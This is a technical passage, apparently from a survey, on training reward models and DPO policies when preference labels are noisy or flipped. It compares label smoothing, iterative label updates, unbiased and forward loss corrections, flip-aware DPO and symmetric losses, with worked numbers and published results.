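|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 2.20 |
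| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 3.90 | 4.60 |

When labels flip, q replaces p. With p = 0.9 and η = 0.2, the probability settles at 0.62 and the margin at 0.47, less than half the 1.05 from plain training. CALS varies the smoothing sensibly between pairs, but like fixed smoothing, it further shrinks margins that the flips have already reduced.

Huang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B and Starchat2-15B on preference data from UltraFeedback and Orca. CALS responses beat those of ordinary DPO more often than they lost, both when judged by GPT-4 and when judged by a reward model called ArmoRM, but the text doesn't give the size of the gain. With Zephyr-7B, CALS also beat DPO with a fixed smoothing weight equal to CALS's starting value, which is the more relevant comparison. ArmoRM is not a fully independent judge, since the comparison used its score for UltraFeedback's own quality rating. These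 results all concern DPO, so they do not show whether CALS improves an explicit reward model.

### Iterative data smoothing

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) starts from a problem with rarely compared responses. In its example, response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have true rewards of 0. The dataset compares 1 with 2 a thousand times but 1 with 3 only once. That single comparison favours response 3 with probability 0.27. When it does, plain training raises the learned reward of response 3 without limit, and a policy that maximizes this reward picks response 3 instead of response 1.

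Their method updates the labels as well as the model. Each target y starts at the recorded label, and after each epoch it moves towards the model's prediction:

new y = (1 − γ)y + γσ(u),

where γ is the label update rate. With γ = 0.7 and a prediction of 0.6 for the response marked better, the target drops from 1 to 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72.

The protection comes from the reward differences and the targets changing at different speeds. A reward difference changes at a rate proportional to the number of comparisons for that pair, while targets change at the same rate for every pair. For the pair with a thousand comparisons, the reward difference matches the observed frequencies before the targets have moved much. For the pair with one comparison, the reward difference is still near zero when the target gets close to 1/2, and after that little pushes the rewards apart. The reward for response 3 therefore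 ends up close to the reward for response 1 instead of infinitely far above it.

This works only if training stops early enough. Zhu and colleagues prove that when a pair's labels disagree, the method has a single resting point, where the target is 1/2 and both rewards are equal. If training ran long enough, it would erase every such preference. Their analysis therefore assumes that the targets of frequently compared pairs hardly move during training. Another version keeps the labels and multiplies each pair's loss by max(2c − 1, 0), where c is a running estimate of the model's confidence in the label. The true rewards are a resting point of this version, but it performed worse in practice and also overfitted.

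The main experiment used explicit reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters and pairs from HH-RLHF. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human annotators. It labelled the training pairs by sampling preferences from the Bradley–Terry model and later scored the trained policies. Plain training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the test loss with updated labels kept falling. During PPO, the policy trained with the plain reward model started to lose true reward within a few thousand steps, while the policy trained with the updated-label model kept improving. In a second experiment on summaries, the two reward models differed little in loss and accuracy, but their policies differed significantly. Average accuracy can hide a few extreme rewards that a policy learns to exploit. The method is designed to prevent these extreme rewards.

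The theory applies only loosely to language data. A typical pair of responses appears once, so "rarely compared" has to mean "unlike the other training pairs", and the theory does not cover how a network generalizes between pairs.

### Smoothing only where ratings are unanimous

*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rates single responses instead of comparing two. Each response has a target distribution over six categories that combine helpfulness with harmlessness, such as "helpful, harmless" with a reward of 1 and "not helpful, harmful" with a reward of −3. The response's reward is the average of the category rewards, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

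Li and colleagues' targeted smoothing changes only distributions that put all the probability on one category. It lowers that category from 1 to 0.999 and gives the remaining 0.001 to the next most likely category. Ordinary smoothing spreads the probability over all six categories, including ones nobody would choose. For a response that everyone calls helpful and harmless, moving 0.001 to the neighbouring category, which has a reward of 0.5, lowers the average reward by 0.0005, while spreading the same amount evenly over the other five lowers it by 0.0022. They prove a general version of this result, using a distance that measures how far probability moves between categories.

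A comparison has only two outcomes, so there is no unlikely category to avoid, but the rule of smoothing only unanimous pairs still applies. A 4-to-1 split would keep its target of 0.8, while a 5-to-0 vote would get 0.999 and a target margin of 6.91, which is finite but too large to restrain the reward model much.

The policy results give little evidence that smoothing alone helps. Human judges chose the best of five Llama-2 policies on prompts from an unfamiliar dataset. They picked the policy trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model 17.0% of the time and the one trained with the full method 29.7% of the time. A variant that used the same kind of targets with an ordinary cross-entropy loss won 17.8% of the time, so most of the gain seems to come from the distance-based loss. The target distributions were generated by a commercial language model, so they simulate the judgments of a crowd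 of annotators and don't record real ones.

### Geometric averaging

The targets above pull the margin towards a finite value. Geometric averaging uses the soft label to decide how much a pair should count. It replaces the likelihood of the preferred response in DPO with a weighted geometric average of both responses' likelihoods, with weights t and 1 − t, and swaps these weights for the other response. Taking logarithms and subtracting leaves the original margin times 2t − 1, so the loss is

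ℓ((2t − 1)z), with t between 1/2 and 1.

A tie has t = 1/2 and drops out, and a unanimous pair keeps the plain loss. The resulting method is called GDPO. Its weight on raising the margin is (2t − 1)σ(−(2t − 1)z), compared with t − σ(z) for cDPO using the same label:

| Soft label t | Both methods, z = 0 | cDPO, z = 2 | GDPO, z = 2 | cDPO, z = 4 | GDPO, z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.33 | 0.05 | −0.43 | 0.04 |
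| 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.14 | −0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.02 |

The two methods start identically, but as margins grow, cDPO strongly reduces the margins of near ties, while GDPO keeps widening every margin. GDPO has no finite target, so its margins do not represent preference probabilities. It also gives clear pairs more weight than near ties only while margins are small. At z = 4, a near tie has the larger weight.

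The policies were PaLM 2-XS models, and PaLM 2-L both labeled the pairs and judged the results. On a dataset of everyday plans with many moderate labels, the policies beat GPT-4's plans in 66.2% of cases with DPO, 35.7% with cDPO and 72.4% with GDPO. On the Anthropic helpfulness data, the win rates against PaLM 2-L were 86.2%, 83.3% and 88.9%, respectively. cDPO used pair-specific labels but had lower win rates than DPO with binary labels, so pair-specific labels did not help by themselves.

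*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. On average, cDPO was the best of the three at predicting which response the rater preferred. In a toy problem with 100 actions and an explicit reward, it also fitted the data accurately, but its policy still put the most probability on a common action with low reward. Reward scale could explain much of this result. The toy policy was proportional to the data distribution times e^r, so scaling up the rewards moves it further from common actions even if the ranking of actions by reward stays the same. A smaller penalty β might have had the same effect for cDPO.

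### When the model's own errors set the target

Vote shares come from outside the model. CALS and iterative data smoothing use the model's predictions, which raises the possibility that an early error confirms itself. Suppose a network has learned that longer answers are better, and it gives a correct label for a short answer a probability of only 0.2. Each training step corrects this with a weight equal to the target minus 0.2:

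| Method | Target for the response marked better | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Fixed smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| CALS, labels contradict 30% of the bin | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Iterative data smoothing, one update at γ = 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| The model's own prediction as the target | 0.20 | 0.00 |

CALS passes this test fairly well. Its α stays below 1/2, so it can slow the correction but never reverse a label. α is also zero by definition where labels differ from the model's predictions at least half the time, which restores the plain loss where the model is least reliable. CALS is weaker when training repeats the same pairs. Once a network has memorized its labels, its predictions match them, so new counts lower α when smoothing would be most useful.

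Iterative data smoothing can reverse a recorded label. At γ = 0.7, the first update moves the target below 1/2 if the model gives the response marked better a probability under 0.29. If that probability is 0.20, the target becomes 0.44. If the next epoch then raises the prediction to 0.30, the second update sets the target at 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.34, which is so close to the prediction that training on the pair almost stops changing it. After five updates, the recorded label contributes only 0.3⁵, or 0.2%, of the target. When a pair has a single label and the target has converged to the model's prediction, only training on other pairs can change that prediction, whether or not it is correct.

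The same arithmetic would remove a flipped label, so the outcome depends on whether the model or the label is right more often when they disagree. Suppose each pair has one correct answer, the model picks it with probability a, and the model's errors are independent of the label errors. The model is right and the label wrong with probability aη, and the label is right and the model wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − η). Trusting the model over the label therefore helps only if a > 1 − η. With η = 0.2, the model must pick the correct answer on more than 80% of all pairs. It may well fall short of this early in training, which is a reason to wait before the first update or use a smaller γ.

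Zhu and colleagues found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint after each epoch, because bad updated labels could hurt the model. They chose the checkpoint using separate validation labels, so this check would miss any bias that those labels share with the training labels. The label errors in their experiment were random, so it didn't test the harder case in which annotators and the model are both biased towards longer answers. In that case the model confidently predicts the wrong labels, which makes them look reliable.

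When the model labels its own pairs, there is no outside check on the labels. With cDPO's loss, a target equal to the current prediction gives a gradient of zero, so the model learns nothing. GDPO widens the margin in the direction the model already favours. In a test on the planning data, where the policy labelled its own new responses, GDPO still improved and did better than DPO, which had turned the same uncertain preferences into hard labels. Self-labelling can therefore help when the model's initial rankings are mostly right, but the loss does not correct the wrong ones.

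## Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Flipped labels shrink the ideal margin. Label smoothing shrinks it further, and soft targets based on vote shares leave the shrinkage from flips uncorrected. Two corrections can undo that shrinkage if the flip rate is known. The unbiased correction changes the loss so that the effect of flips cancels on average. The forward correction changes the model's prediction so that it describes the labels after flipping. Both need an assumed flip rate ε, which may differ from the true rate η. When ε = η and labels are plentiful, the two corrections lead to the same reward, but they treat individual labels very differently.

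### Making flips cancel on average

In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave an unbiased estimator of any loss for two-class problems with randomly flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to preference pairs. With the logistic loss ℓ, the corrected loss is

L(z) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

If the clean label has margin z, the recorded label has margin z with probability 1 − ε and −z with probability ε. Averaging the numerator over these two cases gives

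(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(−z) − εℓ(z)]
= [(1 − ε)² − ε²]ℓ(z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z),

and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves ℓ(z), the loss on the clean label. The proof doesn't use the logistic formula, so it holds for any loss written in terms of z.

If the model orders a pair correctly with a reward difference of 2.20 and ε = η = 0.2, the plain loss is 0.105 on a correct label and 2.303 on a wrong one, which averages 0.545 over the flips. The corrected loss is −0.627 on a correct label and 3.035 on a wrong one. Its average is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, which equals the plain loss without flips.

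Substituting ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, as for label smoothing, gives

L(z) = ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

The label-smoothed loss is ℓ(z) + αz. The correction also adds a linear term to the plain loss, but with a slope of the opposite sign, so it lowers the loss at large margins, whereas smoothing raises it. At ε = 0.1, the correction equals smoothing with α = −0.125.

The methods also have opposite effects on the ideal probability. Smoothing moves the observed share q to α + (1 − 2α)q. Setting the derivative of the average corrected loss to zero gives

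σ(u) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

which reverses that step when ε = α. In the running example, q = 0.74 and ε = 0.2 give 0.54/0.6 = 0.9, and the ideal margin returns from 1.05 to 2.20.

When margins are small, the correction mainly scales up the rewards. The approximation that gave a factor of 1 − 2α for smoothing gives 1/(1 − 2ε) here, so at ε = 0.1 the correction multiplies every reward by 1.25 and leaves their order unchanged.

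With larger margins, the correction can also improve the order, because it removes an inconsistency that uniform flips create. In the earlier example with A, B and C, no single reward function could produce all three margins after the flips. The correction restores the original margins, which do add up, so a model can fit all three without distorting any rewards.

### Margins without a ceiling

Each training step on the corrected loss raises the margin z with a weight of σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which is the uncorrected loss's weight, σ(−z), plus a constant. The constant is 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 0.333 at ε = 0.2.

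The correction adds this constant to the weight of every label, correct or wrong. On a clear pair with a reward difference of 2.20 and ε = 0.1, a correct label has a weight of 0.22 instead of 0.10, and a wrong label has a weight of 1.03 instead of 0.90. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their updates push harder in the wrong direction on flipped pairs. The correction works because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so adding the same amount to every weight pushes in the right direction on balance. It therefore needs many labels on the same pair, or on pairs the network treats as similar.

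When each pair has one label and the network is flexible enough to fit each pair separately, nothing offsets the constant. The weight never reaches zero, and the loss falls towards minus infinity as margins grow. Plain training also keeps raising memorized margins, but much more slowly. If a pair's margin starts at 0, can move freely, and grows at a rate equal to its weight, then after 1,000 units of training it reaches 6.9 under the plain loss and about 127 under the corrected loss with ε = 0.1. The reward difference grows in the direction of the recorded label, so a memorized flip ends up with a very large difference in the wrong direction.

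This problem arises because the logistic loss flattens out as z grows, so the correction's linear term dominates. With IPO's squared loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues write as (z − 1/2)², their correction only moves the target from z = 0.5 to z = 0.5/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.625 at ε = 0.1.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018) show that the unbiased estimator leads to an efficient algorithm if the loss satisfies a simple symmetry condition. For the logistic loss, the correction only adds a linear term, which doesn't change the curvature, so the corrected loss stays convex in z. Convexity makes any minimum easy to find, but it doesn't guarantee that a finite one exists.

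### What the theory guarantees

Chowdhury and colleagues call DPO with this loss robust DPO, or rDPO, and bound the distance between the parameters it learns and those of the optimal policy. In the simplest case the bound is proportional to

[1/(γβ(1 − 2ε))] · √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of comparisons, β is the penalty strength in DPO, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins the model can produce. Multiplying the corrected loss by 1 − 2ε shows where that factor comes from. The multiplied loss has only 1 − 2ε times the curvature of the plain loss, while the random variation in its gradient can be as large as before. The minimum is flatter, so the same amount of noise moves the solution further.

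The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of this factor:

| Flip rate ε | Factor on the error bound | Factor on the data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| 0.3 | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Clean labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and every label flips independently at the same rate, which the developer knows.
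- The policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalization, as if training changed only the last layer of the network. For a neural network, the bound has an extra term that doesn't vanish with more data.
- Features and parameters are bounded.
- Responses from the starting model cover every direction in feature space, so that the comparisons carry information about every parameter.

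The boundedness assumption rules out the runaway margins described above. However, the guarantee weakens quickly as the permitted margins grow, because 1/γ rises from 4 when the limit is zero to about 100 when it is 4.6. Since the result is an upper bound for one method, it doesn't show that rDPO beats plain DPO or the forward correction on a given dataset.

The variance of the corrected loss depends similarly on the margin. For a fixed clean label, Chowdhury and colleagues derive a formula that simplifies to ε(1 − ε)z²/(1 − 2ε)² for the logistic loss. With ε = 0.2 and z = 2.20, the standard deviation is 1.47, fourteen times the clean loss of 0.105. This noise matters little when averaged over a large batch, but it can overwhelm the signal from a handful of similar pairs.

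Chowdhury and colleagues also use the corrected loss to train an explicit reward model, then train a policy with PPO. They call this robust PPO (rPPO). The loss is still unbiased, but they state the error bounds only for DPO policies. In their tests, the corrected loss did better than plain and smoothed training in both settings. They also extend the correction to rankings of more than two responses.

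### Passing the prediction through the flips

The forward correction leaves the label alone and changes the prediction. If the model gives the response marked better a probability of σ(z) on clean labels, then its probability of being marked better after flips is (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

F(z) = −log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

With many labels on a pair, the best prediction of the recorded labels equals the observed share q. If ε = η, this means η + (1 − 2η)σ(u) = η + (1 − 2η)p, so σ(u) = p, and the reward difference u is the same as it would be with clean labels.

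Chowdhury and colleagues mention this loss but set it aside because its average over flips differs from the clean loss. It does differ, but what the model learns depends on where the minimum is, and with the right flip rate the minimum is at p. Their experiments don't include the forward correction, so they don't compare the two.

F(z) lies between −log(1 − ε) and −log ε, or 0.11 and 2.30 at ε = 0.1, so no single label can contribute an extreme loss. Each training step raises the margin with a weight of

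σ(−z) · (1 − 2ε)σ(z) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)].

The fraction is close to 1 − ε/(1 − ε), or 0.89 at ε = 0.1, when the model strongly agrees with the label, and close to zero when it strongly disagrees. Comparing the four losses at a rate of 0.1 shows the effect:

| Margin z | Plain | Smoothing | Unbiased correction | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| −2.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.40 |
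| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 5.00 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The forward weight peaks at 0.50 when the margin is −1.10 and declines on either side. Under the forward loss, a label that contradicts a confident model therefore has almost no effect, whereas under the other three losses such a label has the largest effect.

Bayes' rule explains this pattern. Given the model's current prediction, the probability that a clean label would agree with the recorded one is

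c = (1 − ε)σ(z) / [(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)],

and the forward weight equals c − σ(z). The forward correction therefore acts like a soft target that training recalculates at every step. At z = −5 and ε = 0.1, c is 0.06, so the label is probably a flip if the model is right.

The model's own errors can therefore sustain themselves, as they can with targets based on its predictions. For the earlier network, which gives a correct label a probability of only 0.2, the forward correction at ε = 0.1 sets a target of 0.69 and a weight of 0.49. The weight is 0.80 in plain training and 0.93 with the unbiased correction. For ε below one half the weight is always positive, so the loss can slow the repair of such an error but can't reverse a label. A network that very confidently contradicts correct labels will take a long time to recover.

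Label smoothing came to look like a remedy for known flips because its loss is an upper bound on the forward loss. Chowdhury and colleagues show this for the cDPO loss with α = ε, using Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms). The two losses are equal at z = 0, but at z = 5 and ε = 0.1, the forward loss is 0.11 and the smoothed loss is 0.51. At this ε, the smoothed loss has its minimum at z = 2.20, while the forward loss keeps falling as z grows, so minimizing the bound leads to a different reward from minimizing the forward loss.

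### The random answers assumed in 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the forward correction in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early and influential paper on learning rewards from human comparisons. They asked contractors to compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers uniformly at random, reasoning that people make errors at some constant rate even when one clip is far better.

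The original paper adjusted the prediction, although later papers sometimes describe the method as a soft label. The recorded label put all its weight on the clip the contractor chose. Treating 10% of answers as random, the paper changed the predicted probability of that choice from σ(u) to 0.9σ(u) + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 + 0.9σ(u). Half of random answers are right by luck, so this is the forward correction with ε = 0.05.

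Confusing the soft label with the 2017 loss changes the result, because only the soft label limits the margin. The soft label of 0.95 that Lee and colleagues tested on the simulated walker stops raising the margin at 2.94, where the 2017 loss still has a positive weight of 0.05. The 2017 system instead limits the rewards with a penalty on large network weights, which Christiano and colleagues adjusted to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also rescaled the learned rewards to a constant standard deviation before training the policy. This removes any overall change in scale, so the correction could help the policy only by changing the relative sizes or the order of the rewards. They report that their set of modifications, which includes the random-answer assumption, helped in early experiments.

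### When the assumed rate is wrong

Both corrections aim at a probability of (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), whatever the true flip rate. Subtracting one half gives (q − 1/2)/(1 − 2ε), so a wrong ε below one half doesn't reverse the ideal order of any pair. It does change the size of the margin, and the change is much greater on clear pairs. With a true rate of η = 0.1, the ideal margins are:

| Clean probability p | Observed q | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
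|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.82 | 2.20 | 2.94 | none |

For the last entry, the target is (0.86 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.1. No probability can exceed 1, so there is no finite solution, even with unlimited labels on the pair. With these rates, the same is true for every pair whose clean probability is at least 0.875.

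When the assumed rate is too high, both losses push the margin towards infinity. At large margins, the unbiased loss keeps pushing with an average weight of 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, while the forward loss's weight fades towards zero, so the margin grows only slowly. Assuming too low a rate is a much smaller problem for either method, because it restores only part of the lost margin. A low estimate is therefore safer when the rate is uncertain.

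A correct average flip rate isn't sufficient if errors are concentrated on close pairs, because it overcorrects clear pairs, where overcorrection does the most damage. The repeated comparisons described earlier suggested a flip rate of about 0.15 for strong preferences, below the overall 0.2. For a clear pair with p = 0.98 and η = 0.15, q = 0.836. Correcting with the average rate of 0.2 gives a target probability of 0.636/0.6 = 1.06, so there is again no finite solution.

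### Choosing the rate

The theory assumes ε is known, but in practice developers tune it. On Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, Chowdhury and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, measured how often the implicit reward agreed with the labels in part of the test set, and chose 0.1. This was the lowest of the four, so a lower rate might have worked better.

Error-detection software would give a very different estimate of the flip rate for the same family of data. Pan and colleagues found that it flagged 39% of samples in HH-RLHF, compared with 6% in UltraFeedback and 4% in HelpSteer. Using 0.39 as ε would add 1.77 to every gradient weight, while 0.1 adds 0.125. The correction should not remove any honest disagreement among the flagged samples, because doing so would turn a preference shared by 80% of people into near unanimity.

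Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing ε, because changing ε mainly affects the size of the margins, which accuracy doesn't measure. If validation labels also flip uniformly, the model that orders pairs best still has the highest expected accuracy, but the differences in expected accuracy between models are multiplied by 1 − 2η. The plain logistic loss on flipped validation labels is a worse guide. Its expected value is lowest for the model that predicts q, so it tends to favour no correction.

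Scoring each candidate model with the forward loss at its own ε gives a fairer comparison, because every model then predicts the same recorded labels. In the example with A, B and C, where η = 0.2 and each pair is equally common, the best uncorrected model has an average loss of 0.558, and the forward-corrected model with the right rate has 0.552. The losses differ because only the right rate lets one reward function fit all three pairs. The difference is small, and variation between training runs could easily hide it. The comparison also relies on clean preferences following Bradley–Terry exactly.

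Another option is to measure the flip rate on control pairs where one response is indisputably better. If annotators mislabel 16 of 200 such pairs, the estimate is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.02. Annotators probably make fewer mistakes on these pairs than on the rest, so the estimate will tend to be low, which is safer than being too high.

### A flip rate for each pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) replaces the single flip rate with one that depends on the pair. Its method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), uses the forward correction with a flip rate ε(x) that a logistic regression predicts from six features. These are the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the current policy, and of their implicit rewards. None of them depends on which response the label favours.

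Unlike a uniform rate, ε(x) may exceed one half. The gradient weight is zero at ε(x) = 0.5 and negative above it, so training then lowers the margin, in effect reversing the label. For example, the weight is −0.14 when ε(x) = 0.7 and the model gives the response marked better a probability of 0.3.

Training alternates between the flip model and the policy. It begins with a warmup phase in which the flip model learns from the policy's early predictions. Xu and colleagues reason that these predictions should be a fair reference for judging labels because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize noisy labels.

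They prove that the loss on flipped data has the same minimizer as the plain loss on clean data, given the correct flip rates. They also prove that the flip model converges quickly to the correct rates, given the correct clean preference probabilities. Each theorem therefore assumes the quantity that the other recovers, but in practice the method has to learn both from one set of labels. Replacing p with 1 − p and ε(x) with 1 − ε(x) leaves the observed probability unchanged, so the labels alone can't distinguish a group of correctly labelled pairs from a group in which the true preferences are the opposite and every label is flipped. The method relies on the simple flip model and the warmup to choose between these explanations.

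The ablation supports this reading. On Anthropic's HH_Golden dataset with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was between 77.0% and 85.0% without warmup and between 96.8% and 98.6% with it.

For the main tests, Xu and colleagues generated flips with a randomly initialized logistic model of the pair's features. They flipped a label whenever this model's output exceeded 0.8 and tuned the model to reach the desired total. Flips were therefore predictable from the features, and every label in the affected region was wrong. The flip model that FA-DPO learned had access only to the length features, to imitate an imperfect match. The policy with one billion parameters, Pythia-1B, reached these accuracies in percent on clean HH_Golden test pairs:

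| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| 10% | 93.5 | 93.2 | 96.7 | 99.2 |
| 20% | 83.5 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 98.1 |
| 30% | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 99.0 |
| 40% | 58.6 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 98.8 |

A model that learned the recorded labels perfectly, including the rule behind the flips, would score 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% in the last four rows. DPO and cDPO stay within four points of these figures, which suggests that they learned the rule. rDPO does better at 10% and 20% but loses its advantage at higher flip rates. Its correction assumes that correct labels outnumber wrong ones among similar pairs, but the affected region has no correct labels.

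Results with larger models and UltraFeedback were similar. With 40% of labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B was 78.9% accurate with FA-DPO and between 64.0% and 65.7% accurate with the other three methods. GPT-4o also compared the trained models' responses with those of the starting model. Counting ties as half a win, the win rate was 68.5% for FA-DPO and 56.1% for both DPO and cDPO.

Better accuracy did not always produce a much better policy. For Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback with 40% flips, plain DPO was 51.9% accurate, close to guessing, but won 64.4% of comparisons with the starting model. FA-DPO was 70.8% accurate and won 69.8%.

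These tests favour FA-DPO, because its flip model has the same form as the process that generated the flips. The runs without added flips, where only the datasets' own errors remain, are closer to ordinary use. In those runs, Pythia-1B reached 73.1% accuracy on UltraFeedback with FA-DPO using all six features and 68.2% with DPO, but the win rates were practically equal, at 66.9% and 67.0% respectively. The derivation also covers explicit reward models, but all of these results concern DPO.

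### Forward correction on explicit rewards

Pan and colleagues provide a test of forward correction on explicit rewards, although their models score single responses instead of learning from pairs. They split ratings at the mean into two classes, flipped some of the training labels in a way that depended on the response, and trained a small three-layer network on fixed features from an existing language reward model. Forward correction reduced the mean squared error on clean test labels slightly:

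| Dataset | Squared error, plain | Squared error, forward | Absolute error, plain | Absolute error, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.258 | 0.205 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.315 | 0.267 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.273 | 0.113 |

The absolute error fell by much more than the squared error, which suggests that the correction mainly pushed predictions towards 0 and 1. If test labels are binary, a perfectly calibrated model has an absolute error twice its squared error. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the ratio of absolute to squared error was 3.1 with plain training, a sign of underconfident predictions, and 1.4 with forward correction, a sign of overconfident ones. On the other two datasets, the correction brought the ratio closer to 2.

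Most of the other noise-handling methods in the comparison had lower squared errors than forward correction. Pan and colleagues' method, which leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar responses, reached 0.063, 0.107 and 0.057. Forward correction was at a disadvantage because it used one flip rate per class, while the chance of a flip varied from response to response. Pan and colleagues also trained policies with some of their reward models, but not with those that used forward correction.

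## Symmetric and bounded losses

Both corrections need an assumed flip rate, and if that rate is too high, clear pairs have no finite solution. A symmetric loss doesn't need an assumed flip rate, because uniform flips don't change which reward function minimizes the expected loss. However, the learned margins no longer indicate how strong a preference is.

### Why symmetric losses need no flip rate

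Let ℓ now stand for any loss on the margin. The loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K for every z, where K is a constant. If the clean label has margin z, the expected loss after uniform flips is

(1 − η)ℓ(z) + ηℓ(−z) = (1 − η)ℓ(z) + η[K − ℓ(z)] = (1 − 2η)ℓ(z) + ηK.

Flipping labels with probability η multiplies the expected clean loss by 1 − 2η and adds a constant. Neither the factor nor the constant depends on the reward function, and the factor is positive when η < 1/2. A reward function with a lower expected loss than another on clean labels therefore also has a lower expected loss on noisy labels.

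The condition also implies that the loss has the same slope at z and −z, so a wrong label on any pair has the same weight as a correct one. With the logistic loss, a wrong label has nine times the weight of a correct one when the reward difference is 2.20. At η = 0.2, the average push is then 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.90 = −0.10, which shrinks a correct margin. With the sigmoid loss, σ(−z), both labels have a weight of 0.09, and the average push of 0.05 still widens the margin.

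Smoothing a symmetric loss gives (1 − 2α)ℓ(z) + αK, and the unbiased correction gives [ℓ(z) − εK]/(1 − 2ε). Both multiply the gradient by a constant, which is equivalent to changing the learning rate.

A symmetric loss can preserve the correct order of responses that annotators rarely compare directly. Suppose A, B, C and D have true rewards of 6, 5.5, 3 and 0, and nearly all comparisons are A with D, B with C, and C with D. At η = 0.2, the logistic loss puts A about 1.38 above D, B about 1.12 above C, and C about 1.22 above D. B therefore ends up about 2.34 above D and wrongly outranks A. The symmetric sigmoid loss keeps A first if the data include some comparisons of A with B and enough labels overall.

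Flips still slow learning. As with the unbiased correction, reaching a given accuracy at η = 0.4 takes roughly 25 times as much data as it would without flips.

### Symmetry and boundedness are different properties

The weight in this table is the strength with which a training step raises the margin:

| Loss | Formula | Range | Symmetric | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 0 to ∞ | No | σ(−z) |
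| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 0 to ∞ | No | 1 below z = 1, then 0 |
| Sigmoid | σ(−z) | 0 to 1 | Yes | σ(z)σ(−z) |
| Ramp | (1 − z)/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | Yes | 1/2 between z = −1 and z = 1, otherwise 0 |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | −∞ to ∞ | Yes | 1 everywhere |

The unhinged loss is symmetric but unbounded. The forward correction is the opposite case: its loss is bounded, but it isn't symmetric.

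A loss that is both convex and symmetric must be a straight line. If ℓ(z) is convex, then so is ℓ(−z), which equals K − ℓ(z), so ℓ(z) is also concave. The unhinged loss is therefore the only convex symmetric loss, up to scale and shift. The sigmoid and ramp losses are not convex, so training can get stuck.

A bounded loss limits how much a network can reduce its loss by fitting a flipped label. Suppose a pair with a flipped label has a margin of −5, and the network could raise it to −3 by lowering the margins of ten correctly labelled pairs from 5 to 3. With the logistic loss, this change lowers the loss on the flipped pair by 1.96 and raises the total loss on the other ten by 0.42, so training favours it. With the sigmoid loss, which is bounded, the same change lowers the loss on the flipped pair by only 0.04 and raises the total on the others by 0.41, so training doesn't favour it.

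### What SymPO proves

Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses for explicit reward models and for DPO's implicit reward, and call the DPO version Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO). Their theory covers labels that flip at different rates depending on which position holds the better response. Swapping the two responses also swaps the label and leaves the margin unchanged, so one can randomize the order within every pair without changing the expected loss. The different flip rates then average out to one uniform rate.

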